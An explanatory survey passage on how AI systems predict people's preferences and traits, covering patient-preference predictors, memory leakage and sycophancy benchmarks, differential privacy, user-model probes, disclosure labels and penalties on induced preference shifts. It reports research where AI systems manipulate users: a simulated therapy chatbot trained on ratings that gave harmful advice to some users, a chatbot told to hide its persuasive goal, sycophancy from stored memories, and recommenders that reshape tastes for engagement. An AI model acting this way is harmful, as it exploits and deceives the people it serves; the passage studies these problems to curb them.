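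In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng tested GPT-4 on choices between hypothetical treatments. Given a sample of people's choices, the model predicted others with 70.5% accuracy, which Cheng considers comparable to that of human surrogates. In another experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from the National University of Singapore, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. These figures alone do not show how much better the systems did than always guessing the most common choice.

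No test can fully show whether a model has correctly predicted what an unconscious patient would want, because the patient cannot confirm the prediction. People who are still healthy can describe what they would want, but they might choose differently if they became ill. Relatives may also trust the model too much, since a language model's good and bad guesses can sound equally confident. Earp and colleagues therefore want the model to report how uncertain its predictions are.

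The case for the P4 is strongest when the patient cannot choose. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to pick his own furniture and write his own lectures even if someone else could do it better. Likewise, even if a system correctly predicts Nadia's choice, she should still be allowed to make it. The Singapore team presents its system as an aid to deliberation for people who can still decide. It shows which values favour each option and where those values conflict, and the person can then tell the system that it is wrong about them.

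### Four questions about any use of a prediction

These accounts suggest four questions about any system that acts on a prediction about a person. The first is whether it works through the person's reasons. If the assistant predicts that Nadia would like a cheaper trip that leaves her savings intact, and shows it to her, it gives her something to assess. If it waits for Sunday night, it relies on a mood that she might want to give less weight to. The message alone may not settle the question, because a system that learns from bookings may stop using good reasons when they no longer lead to bookings.

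One test is whether the influence would still work if it were disclosed. The company could imagine adding a note to the offer: "You are seeing this now because you tend to say yes when you dread Monday." If the note would spoil the effect, the offer depends on Nadia's ignorance. The test is useful but imperfect, because a surprise party also depends on ignorance, and an open guilt trip may work even on someone who recognises it.

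Whether a prediction benefits someone is a separate question from whether its use respects her autonomy. A shop that uses a forecast to charge Nadia more may take money from her without interfering with her reasoning. A hidden nudge towards saving may benefit her, but that does not make it respectful. A system that predicts a patient's treatment choices should benefit the patient, but a forecast that the patient would refuse treatment may also benefit a hospital that is short of beds or a relative who expects an inheritance.

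Autonomy depends partly on whether a person can contest a forecast about them. Nadia needs to be able to see the forecast, correct it, stop the company from using it, and complain to somebody outside the company. An unconscious patient can do none of this, so patients need a chance to object earlier, while they can still read the forecast and explain what is wrong with it.

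## Limiting what systems collect, remember and infer

A company that never learns how Nadia feels on Sunday nights cannot use that fact to time an offer. Limits on data can therefore protect people who would never notice a forecast or think to contest it. These limits can apply when a system collects data, keeps it, carries it from one context into another, uses it in an answer or draws a conclusion from it. Limits at the later steps let the system keep more useful information, but they require more trust in the company because it already has the data.

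### Collecting less

Data minimization means collecting only what a task needs, so whether to collect a piece of information depends on the task as well as the kind of information. In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) give the example of a peanut allergy, which an assistant needs to know about when suggesting snacks for a hike but not when writing a program to rename files. A filter that removes all health information would make the snack suggestions worse, and one that removes only names and addresses would send the allergy along with the programming request. The example applies Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether the flow of information suits its context.

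People often tell chatbots far more than they need to. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) searched for the least revealing version of each prompt that still produced an equally good answer. They could redact 85.7% of the sensitive details when GPT-5 was answering, but smaller open models needed more of them. Models asked to predict the least revealing version directly tended to make details vaguer instead of removing them, which left too much information in the prompt.

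An AI agent that browses the web for someone can also reveal facts about them through its clicks. In *SPILLAGE*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave agents shopping requests mixed with irrelevant personal facts and recorded 1,080 runs on Amazon and eBay. A request for glucose test strips, for example, might mention that the user had recently divorced. The agents revealed irrelevant facts about five times as often through clicks and scrolling as through what they typed. Instructing the agents not to reveal these facts did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. But removing the facts from the requests raised task success by up to 17.9%, so collecting less can also make a system more useful.

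### Deleting

Deleting a stored note works well. If Nadia deletes the note that she is vegetarian, it will not appear in later prompts unless the assistant writes it again from an old chat.

Deleting a record does not change a model already trained on it, and the model may still repeat what the record said. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes a chatbot that the South Korean company Scatter Lab trained on people's KakaoTalk messages. The company had tried to remove identifying details, but the chatbot still repeated private conversations to other users.

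### Keeping contexts apart

Many assistants add a user's whole list of memories to every new conversation, so a note about school can affect an answer about a rash. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this cross-domain leakage and tests for it with 200 questions, each paired with irrelevant memories from other areas of life. Each model answered every question three times, and it failed a question if another model judged that an irrelevant memory had distorted at least one of the three answers.

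The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%. GPT-5.2 failed on 4% of the questions, Claude Opus 4.5 on 18% and a reasoning version of Qwen3 on 91%. Failures were most common, at 61%, when memories of education and formative experiences were paired with questions about health. These rates do not measure how often leakage happens in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail. The newest models they tested are also about a year old. When the researchers swapped memories at random between cases, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of the original rate. This suggests that models mostly go wrong when an irrelevant memory resembles the question in some way.

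A company could store memories about work, health and family separately and load only one set at a time. That would keep details about school out of an answer about a rash, but the system might not load a peanut allergy mentioned in a health conversation when the user asked for a recipe. The company could still combine the sets for other purposes, such as choosing advertisements.

### Choosing which memories may affect an answer

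A more flexible approach is to select memories for each question. One method converts the question and each memory into lists of numbers, compares them, and leaves out memories below a similarity threshold. Another uses a second language model to choose the memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried both methods and measured sycophancy and how often models failed to use memories needed to answer the question.

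| Memories the model receives | Irrelevant memory distorts answer | Stored belief causes sycophancy | Useful memory missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 88% | 19–20% |
| Only those very similar to the question | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| Those chosen by another model | 31% | Nearly unchanged | 27% |

The strict similarity filter blocks almost all memories, including useful ones. It excludes "I'm vegetarian" from a question about planning a birthday party because the two sentences have little in common. The second model keeps more of the useful memories but lets most harmful ones through.

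The researchers also tried instructing models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary, which reduced failures but also suppressed useful personalization. An automated search that learned from failed answers produced instructions with a better balance. Under these, the model was to judge how relevant each memory was and never treat the user's beliefs as facts.

Even relevant memories can mislead a model if it misuses them. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with five tasks. A model should ignore a user's mistaken belief when answering a factual question. It should not apply a preference for concise writing to a team report that requires detail, or rank a user's favourite laptop above one with better specifications. It should follow a changed preference instead of the old one, and it should still use valid preferences in personal advice. The table shows the share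 of correct answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the full earlier chat and with each of two memory systems.

| Task | Full earlier chat | Mem0 | A-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore a mistaken belief | 62% | 63% | 61% |
| Keep a preference within its scope | 79% | 28% | 83% |
| Follow evidence over memory | 60% | 42% | 83% |
| Follow the current preference | 78% | 57% | 73% |
| Use preferences in personal advice | 60% | 55% | 58% |

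The choice of memory system clearly matters, but both systems made the model's factual answers less accurate. Without any memory, the model answered 74% of the factual questions correctly.

Better retrieval alone would not fix most of these mistakes. With a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 61% to 62% of the errors in three memory systems came after the system had found the relevant memory. In the task with changed preferences, A-Mem retrieved both the old and the new preference 99% of the time, but the model answered correctly in only 24% of those cases. With Mem0, accuracy was 53% when the system retrieved only the new preference and 26% when it retrieved both. The two figures come from different questions, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that deleting outdated memories can improve accuracy as well as privacy.

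Xiang and colleagues also told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. With the full chat, this raised accuracy by 31.6 points when evidence conflicted with memory. But it lowered accuracy on personal advice by 13 to 21 points, depending on the memory system. Asking "Are you sure?" made the answers worse on average.

### Blocking sensitive inferences

A company can also keep the data but try to stop a system from inferring certain facts. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) considers a model that decides which women see an advertisement. The model is trained on data that include age, education, number of children and contraception. Even without a record of a woman's contraception, the model might combine the other facts into a substitute for it, called a proxy. The paper's method looks for a proxy that also influences who sees the advertisement.

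Another approach alters the data before anyone builds a model. *Optimizing Privacy and Utility Tradeoffs for Group Interests Through Harmonization* (2024) describes the aim in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The altered data should share as little mutual information as possible with a sensitive fact and as much as possible with a useful one. These goals conflict when the two facts are closely related. For example, data that reveal who needs a step-free route also reveal a lot about who has difficulty walking.

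Checking that a system is not inferring a sensitive fact requires knowing that fact for at least some people. Both methods also need a list of facts to protect. In the therapy simulation, the chatbot learned to give harmful advice to users who liked red, and nobody would have thought to put favourite colour on such a list.

### Predictions learned from other people

Nadia cannot fully protect herself by refusing to share data, because a company can train a model on other people's data to learn which characteristics tend to go together, then apply it to the facts it has about her. She may be able to limit those facts, but she has almost no influence over the model, since removing one person from a dataset of millions barely changes what the model learns.

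In *Predictive privacy*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2023) gives the example of Facebook users who state their sexual orientation. They may be a small minority, but they number in the millions. A model can learn from them which Likes go with which orientation, then estimate the orientation of users who deliberately kept it private. Mühlhoff says that such a system violates a person's predictive privacy if it predicts personal information without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. Even a wrong prediction can violate it, because an employer who wrongly predicts a pregnancy can still reject the applicant.

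Anonymous data are enough to train such a model, since training requires only each person's Likes and orientation, not their identity. Someone who agrees to share data therefore also decides for other people. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) measured a related effect in a social network, where users' sexual orientation became easier to predict as the network grew and as its members shared more about themselves. The study did not show that any company was making such predictions.

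Refusing to share can still help if the system has little more than someone's demographics, but the protection disappears quickly once they share more, since a fifth of an interview was enough for most of the gain in accuracy. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) disputes the belief that "every fact about an individual reveals every other fact about that individual", and systems' poor predictions of how people react to unfamiliar questions support its argument. A company could learn from other people's data that many office workers dread Mondays, but probably not that Nadia would respond by booking a holiday on credit.

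### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. Let *K* be a computation that includes some randomness, and let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be any two datasets that differ in one person's record. *K* is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

If ε is zero, every result is equally likely whatever that person's record contains. A larger ε allows the record to make more difference.

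Fioretto and colleagues illustrate the idea with a survey method from 1965. Each person secretly flips a coin before answering a sensitive question. On tails they tell the truth, and on heads they flip again and say yes for heads or no for tails. People with the trait say yes with probability 3/4, and people without it say yes with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can be sure whether a person who says yes has the trait, but the researcher can still estimate how many people do. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, about 300 have the trait, because 3/4 × 300 + 1/4 × 700 = 400.

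Differential privacy's guarantee does not cover what the results reveal about people in general. If a study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer may raise the premium of a participant it knows smokes. The study has harmed him, but the insurer would have done the same if he had not taken part. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) recounts that Cynthia Dwork, one of the technique's inventors, acknowledged this limit from the start.

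The statistician Tore Dalenius wanted a database to teach nobody anything about a person that they could not learn without it. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) shows why this goal is unrealistic. If a database reveals that 99 of 100 people in Alice's postal area smoke, anyone can guess that she does too. Dwork proved that no database can meet Dalenius's goal and still publish useful statistics.

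A company could train a model with differential privacy and still use it to predict Nadia's health or spending. Differential privacy guarantees that the model would be almost the same without her data, so leaving it out would hardly change the model's predictions about her. In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination and social sorting*, Mühlhoff calls differential privacy and predictive privacy "antagonists", because a promise of anonymity makes people more willing to supply the training data. *You Still See Me* (2024) warns that what a system learns from people like you, even with privacy protections, can help it target you.

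For this reason, differential privacy should not be presented as protection against prediction, but it still has uses. It can reduce the risk of a chatbot repeating someone's messages, as Scatter Lab's chatbot did. It is of little use for an assistant's memory, which has to contain accurate facts about one person.

### What users can do

A temporary chat keeps old memories out of a new conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues found that turning memory off substantially reduced sycophancy, though they did not test temporary chats specifically. But the user has to explain relevant circumstances again, and the provider still receives the new messages, from which the model can make new inferences.

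Users can also reword what they send. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of doing this in 792 scenarios. An AI wrote messages for someone with a private fact to protect, such as an employee who needed time off for a job interview. It could leave out the fact, describe it vaguely or replace it with something plausible but false, such as a training session. A simulated recipient asked two follow-up questions, and another model then tried to guess the fact. The table averages results from seven models, counting a correct guess as 1 and a guess in the right category as 0.5.

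| Treatment of the private fact | Leakage | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 100% |
| Leave it out | 0.16 | 87% |
| Make it vague | 0.24 | 85% |
| Replace it with something false | 0.22 | 98% |

Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing a fact with a false one because this gives the best combination of privacy and usefulness, although leaving the fact out leaked less with every model. Vague messages did worst under follow-up questions, which raised the share of exact guesses by 11.8 percentage points for vague messages and 3.9 for false ones.

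These messages went to other people, such as managers and partners, so the results apply only loosely to prompts for an assistant. Changing an employer's name in a prompt is usually harmless, but someone who invents a different illness will get advice for the wrong illness, and the assistant may remember the invented one. The researchers exclude medical, legal and safety matters for similar reasons. People also cannot make some requests without revealing what they are about, such as asking an employer for a schedule that fits around chemotherapy.

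Software can do the rewording. *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (2026) reports a system for AI-written emails that kept 98.1% of the details it was allowed to share and produced usable emails 92.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues trained a small model to run on the user's device and rewrite prompts before they reach a larger remote model. A local model then combined the remote model's answer with the original question. In training, a rewrite received the lowest score if any unnecessary sensitive detail remained. Otherwise, its score rose with the share of necessary details it kept and fell if it was too long.

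Running a model entirely on the device sends nothing to a provider, but it does not hide what an agent does on other companies' websites. A small local model also usually gives less useful answers than a large remote one. Rewriting requests to remove sensitive details before sending them to a remote model raised average usefulness by up to 10.1 points compared with on-device methods. However, rewriting can remove too much, especially in medicine, where the answer may depend on a sensitive detail.

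### Keeping human weaknesses out of training data

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Martin Skladany (2025) proposes limiting what AI systems learn about people in general. He wants lawmakers to ban behavioural economics and neuroscience research from AI training data, including research on loss aversion, anchoring, herd behaviour and the effect of time pressure on decisions. Skladany calls such limits "datarails". He argues that guardrails on a model's output cannot catch every harmful answer, so it would be safer if the model had never learned how to exploit these weaknesses.

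A ban might make it harder for someone to get a ready-made manipulation plan from a chatbot, but ordinary text is full of the same knowledge. Novels describe people who give in to flattery, and shop advertisements use deadlines and crossed-out prices without citing any research. A model can also find weaknesses without reading about them. The adversary in the game with two squares found them from choices, and the therapy chatbot found them from ratings. A better target would be records of which approach worked on which person, since a system can learn directly from these how to exploit individuals.

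The ban would also remove knowledge that protects people. An assistant that has learned about loss aversion can explain why a sales offer feels urgent, and neuroscience helps it answer questions about strokes, dementia or addiction. The assistant may also need such knowledge to recognise distress. Mühlhoff cites research that used social-media data to predict depression, and Facebook's statement that it can recognise potentially suicidal users from their posts. The same prediction could lead to an offer of help or to an advertisement timed for when the user feels worst. A ban on the research would probably make the help less reliable without preventing the advertisement, because a company could still use clicks to learn when people are most likely to buy.

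### The cost of knowing less

People who could be harmed most by a sensitive inference may also benefit most from an assistant that knows the fact. A blind user should not have to ask for image descriptions in every conversation, and a student with dyslexia may learn faster from a tutor that remembers which explanations worked. None of these studies measured losses in learning or accessibility, but the memory tests suggest they could be serious if a limit removes relevant facts along with irrelevant ones.

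For needs like these, it would be better to let people state the fact themselves and limit what the company may do with it. The blind user could allow the assistant to use the information to describe images but not to choose advertisements or set prices. The user would still have to trust the company to respect that limit, because the stored note would look the same whether or not the company complied.

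## Showing people the model held about them

A company could tell the blind user four things about its use of her data: that it profiles her, what it has inferred, how the profile changed a particular answer, and what the system is trying to achieve. It can disclose one of these without the rest. New York's price label, for example, discloses only that a seller used personal data.

Suppose the company behind Nadia's assistant added a note to the holiday offer on Sunday night. What she could do would depend on what the note disclosed:

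| What the company discloses | The note | What Nadia can do |
|---|---|---|
| That it profiles her | "We use your chats to personalize offers." | Turn memory off, share less or leave |
| What it has inferred | "You seem to dread Mondays." | Correct the inference, delete it or object to it |
| How the profile changed this answer | "We waited until Sunday and left out a cheaper trip." | Ask for the other version and compare |
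| What the system is trying to achieve | "We earn a commission if you book." | Discount the advice and look for reasons against it |

Turning off memory or correcting the profile mostly protects her in the future. To decide about this offer, she needs to know about the timing, the missing trip and the commission.

### A dashboard for the chatbot's view of its user

A company can print a written profile, but someone first has to translate an implicit one into words. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that does this for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta.

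The researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they had language models make up 13,900 of them. The instructions for a male user, for example, asked for a conversation that reflected his gender. After each conversation, they added an unfinished sentence, "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the network's activity at the end of it. At each layer, or stage of computation, this activity is a list *x* of 5,120 numbers. For every category, such as "male" or "older adult", they trained a probe with a list of weights *θ*:

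*p* = σ(*θ* · *x*)

The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and the function σ turns the sum into a probability. On conversations not used in training, the best probes had an accuracy of 0.98 for age, 0.94 for gender, 0.96 for education and 0.97 for socioeconomic status.

The dashboard appears beside the chat. Every attribute starts as "unknown" and, as the conversation continues, changes to the most likely category with a percentage. A user who disagrees can fix an attribute at 0% or 100%. The system then shifts the network's activity from *x* to *x* + *Nv*, where *v* is the direction for the chosen category, taken from a second set of probes, and *N* is the strength of the shift. It applies this shift in ten layers until the new answer is complete.

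Chen and colleagues tested these shifts with 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 compared answers produced under opposite settings and correctly matched them to the settings for 93% to 100% of the questions. Some changes were worrying, such as one in the chatbot's answers about travel to Hawaii. It at first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with the user's status set to low, it said there were no direct flights.

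Nineteen people then used the dashboard to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They strongly wanted to see the profile (6.1 on a seven-point scale) and to have the controls (6.0). Nearly half discovered biased answers by changing the settings. One participant who asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives got an eight-day one when he set his status to low. Three got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

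After six turns of conversation, 78% of the dashboard's labels for participants' age, gender and education were correct. Labelling everyone a college-educated adult woman would have been right 86% of the time, assuming nobody was over 64, because all 19 participants had a college degree and 11 were women.

### Whether the probes found a model of the user

The network computes its activity from the conversation, so anything obvious from the wording should also be predictable from the activity. A high probe score therefore does not show that the network has inferred anything about the user. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) checked this by training classifiers on short runs of words and characters from the same conversations, without using the language model's activity. These classifiers scored 0.92 to 0.98, and all the dashboard's reading probes scored within the margin of error of these results.

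Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the possible improvement over the text it achieves:

*U* = (probe's score − text's score) / (best possible score − text's score)

If the text alone and the probe both give 0.97, *U* is zero. Even a perfect probe could add only 0.03, so this is a poor place to look for a difference.

The reanalysis does not show that Llama lacks a model of its users. The made-up users revealed their traits so clearly that a network could have produced these scores with or without such a model. The experiments that shifted the network's activity are better evidence of a model, since they changed the answers. But shifting the activity in a direction linked to words about dresses could produce advice about dresses even if the network had never estimated anyone's gender. The user study is similarly ambiguous. The dashboard wrongly labelled one man as female while the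 chatbot was suggesting dresses to him, but the wording of his request could have caused both errors.

A decisive test would have to separate the attribute from the wording. Garg's reanalysis of another set of probes, which distinguish true statements from false ones, shows how to do this. Text classifiers trained on comparisons of numbers did no better than chance (0.49) on Spanish–English translations, because the wording they had learned didn't help there. Probes trained on the same comparisons reached 0.97. For user attributes, researchers could train probes on one set of topics and test them on real conversations about unrelated topics, with people whose age and education they know. If the text classifier fell to chance and the probe did not, the network would contain something more general than wording. The test would need a bigger change than moving from GPT-3.5's conversations to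 Llama's, which lowered the text classifier's score only to between 0.76 and 0.90. Researchers would also have to show that the network uses this information, for example by removing it and checking whether its answers to real users change.

A profile based on the wording of people's messages can show them what those messages reveal, but correcting it may not change how the chatbot treats them.

### How people react to inferences from their own chats

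In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could conclude from their chat histories. The researchers' tool extracted facts from each person's messages, drew conclusions from those facts and linked each conclusion to the messages behind it. Participants rated 215 conclusions in total, half of which they chose themselves. The tool added others that it had scored as especially sensitive. Its conclusions may differ from ChatGPT's own profile of these people.

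Most participants were more curious than upset. They rated their comfort 4.0 on average on a five-point scale and considered 77% of the conclusions accurate. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Conclusions that felt both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for those that felt intrusive but not surprising. One participant accepted that she might be socially isolated but had not expected the system to be able to infer it.

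Wrong conclusions made participants uncomfortable somewhat more often than correct ones about private matters. Participants rated 22 conclusions as inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 as accurate and uncomfortable. In one case, a participant had pasted a job description into the chat, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant.

Such mistakes are common when systems build profiles from real chats. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had people check attributes that Llama-3.3-70B had extracted from other users' conversations. More than half of the doubtful ones were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. In a test on 250 attributes, a small model trained on these human judgments flagged unsupported claims and sent them back for revision, which raised the share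 that people accepted from 58% to over 90%. A company could remove many errors itself instead of leaving users to find them.

Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted different controls for different problems, which a single switch for memory doesn't provide. They wanted to correct false conclusions, but some were content for the system to keep accurate ones as long as nobody else could use them. They wanted conclusions tied to a passing task to expire. They also valued the links to their original messages, which let them check whether the system had made something up or misunderstood why they had written a message.

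Participants' comfort depended most on who would use the information. Average comfort was 3.8 when the AI company used a conclusion to improve conversations, 2.6 when advertisers used it, and 2.3 when outside tools used it to act for the person. Some participants wanted to approve each transfer or action, though frequent requests would soon become a burden. The sample was small and very familiar with AI, and people who agree to let a tool analyse their chat history may worry less about profiling than others.

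### When a visible profile earns too much trust

Ten of the 19 people who used the dashboard linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its profile. An accurate profile can be a good reason to expect advice that suits someone's circumstances, but it is not evidence that the company uses the profile in that person's interests. A shop that knows exactly how much Nadia would pay could use that information to charge her more. If she corrects mistakes in her profile, she may get better recommendations, but she also helps the shop predict her behavior more accurately.

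A profile can change people's view of themselves. In Yun, Su and Wang's *AI and My Values* (2026), 20 people talked to a friendly chatbot about their daily lives for about a month. An AI then used the chats to predict their answers to a 57-question survey of values. Averaged by value, its predictions exactly matched people's own ratings 30% of the time and were within one point 64% of the time. Random guesses on the same six-point scale would match exactly 17% of the time. Thirteen of the 20 participants still left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

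One participant had rated the importance of living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The AI predicted 2, because he had never mentioned the subject. When he read the AI's explanation that this was not something he really thought about, he began to agree with it. Yun and colleagues treat this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. But another participant realised from the AI's answers that she had misread some of the survey questions. A fluent explanation can correct a person's mistake or lead them to give up a true belief, and it may be hard to tell which has happened.

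The dashboard's controls sometimes lowered people's trust in the chatbot. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male felt that the chatbot might have been keeping information from her. Comparing answers exposed a fault that an accurate profile alone would not have revealed. Letting people compare answers is therefore a more promising safeguard than showing them the profile, although the evidence comes from a few people's comments.

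### Labels that name the AI

Most labels disclose much less than the dashboard. Many only tell people that a message comes from an AI, and this seems to affect what people think of the source more than how much the message influences them. One experiment described in the research survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) found that people rated a source as less competent when they learned it was an AI, but their opinion of the advice and their intention to use it did not change. In other experiments in the survey, people rated arguments as less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, though these were ratings, not changes of opinion.

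*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured opinions directly. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI had written it, some read that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. This effect differed by 0.1 points between the AI label and no label, with a confidence interval of about two points either way. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it, even though most people believed the labels.

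Labelling a chatbot had just as little effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for a policy using facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Opinions moved 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as an AI. People learned almost nothing new from the label, since at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI.

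### Labels that reveal the goal

A third group in the same experiment also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Their opinions moved 6.3 points, about half as much. They argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label, rather than leaving the conversation sooner.

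This is the clearest evidence that disclosure can protect people. It does not show which part of the disclosure worked. Learning that a chatbot has been instructed to deceive you may matter more than learning that it has a goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices.

A commercial disclosure did much less in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). Participants chose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot simply listed these books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When it was told to promote them, 61.2% did. Warning people about the promotion and labelling every sponsored book lowered this to 55.5%, which was not a significant change. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could be as large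 as about 12 points, but that would still leave roughly two-thirds of the promotion's effect.

The warning and labels roughly doubled participants' score for identifying the promoted books, from 17.9% to 35.1%, but most people still chose a sponsored book. This may have been reasonable, because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so they were probably as good as the others. A chatbot that hid its intentions persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but the score for identifying the promoted books fell to 9.5%.

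### Warnings about targeting

A warning that an advertisement suits the reader's personality can sound like a recommendation. In three studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people real political advertisements from Facebook (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*). Some advertisements matched the participant's openness to experience, and half of these came with a pop-up warning of likely "psychological microtargeting". The table shows how persuasive participants found the advertisements on a five-point scale.

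| Study | Not targeted | Targeted | Targeted, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (666 people) | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 2a (432 people) | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 2b (669 people) | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

Carrella and colleagues' conclusion that the warning had no meaningful effect is a little too strong. The advantage of targeting was small, and they estimate that the warning removed between 12% and 37% of it, though only the last study found a significant reduction. The studies also measured people's ratings of the advertisements, not their political opinions. Participants knew that the targeting used answers they had given in earlier surveys, which may have made it seem acceptable. Earlier research cited in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) found that advertisements become less effective when people learn that a company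 targeted them using data from elsewhere or facts it had inferred.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tried to help people recognise targeted advertising. Women in the UK filled in a short questionnaire about their extraversion and received their score. They then judged which beauty advertisements suited their personality, and were right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for women who had answered an unrelated questionnaire. Just reading a description of extraversion did not help. The study did not test whether recognising an advertisement made it less persuasive.

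Disclosing a system's goal looks more useful than these warnings, but it depends on the company reporting it honestly. The political chatbot's goal was written in its instructions, so the researchers could quote it. The simulated therapy chatbot had no such instructions, so an honest notice would have had to explain what its training rewarded.

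## Training models not to exploit their predictions

A developer could let Nadia's assistant keep what it knows about her but train it never to use that knowledge against her interests. The assistant could still tell that she dreads Mondays. It could use this on a Sunday night to suggest that she sleep on a decision, but not to time a sales offer.

Removing a model's knowledge of people would be a poor substitute for training it not to exploit them, because helping people often requires the same predictions. For example, a tutor who explains compound interest well has predicted which step the student will get wrong. Adding safety examples or filters while still rewarding approval did not work reliably, at least for the simulated therapy chatbot. Some researchers have therefore tried to change what training rewards.

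*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system has an incentive to observe from what it has an incentive to control, using diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. A good assistant has reason to observe Nadia's mood, since a tired person may need a shorter answer, but it should gain nothing by making her mood worse.

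### A penalty for changing people's tastes

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos in a feed, can get more clicks by changing what people like, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes subtracting a penalty for such changes from the score the system maximizes.

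Let *x*ₜ be the item a user picks at step *t* and *u*ₜ the user's preferences at that step, both written as lists of numbers. The item's value to the user is *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. Let *b*ₜ be the preferences the user would have had under some baseline. The shift is then

*D* = expected sum over all steps of (*u*ₜ · *x*ₜ − *b*ₜ · *x*ₜ)

*D* is large when the system satisfies tastes that the user would not have had under the baseline. Carroll and colleagues used two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random. The system maximizes

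engagement − *w*₁ × *D*(initial) − *w*₂ × *D*(random)

In the experiments, both weights were in effect one third, so the penalized system averaged an item's value under the current, initial and random-baseline preferences. Suppose one video is worth 9 under a person's current preferences, which the system has shaped, but only 1 under their initial preferences and 2 under the random-baseline preferences. Another video is worth 6, 5 and 5. A system that counts only current preferences picks the first video, while the penalized system picks the second, which has the higher average (5.3 compared with 4).

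Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers trained a network to estimate them from records of what a recommender showed people and what they picked. They assumed that people are more likely to pick what they value more. They used this assumption to predict each next pick from the estimated preferences, and trained the network until its predictions fit the real picks. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it choose a list of items, simulated the user's pick, added both to the history and repeated the process. Dezfouli and colleagues similarly built their adversary for the game with two squares by training a model of people, then training a second system against it. The defence therefore needs a good predictive model of the people it protects.

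The test used simulated users whose true preferences the researchers knew. These users were more predictable when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could score higher by moving them towards those tastes. The table shows the total value of users' picks under each set of preferences. A short-sighted system considers only the next pick, while a far-sighted one plans ahead.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random baseline | Sum |
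|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

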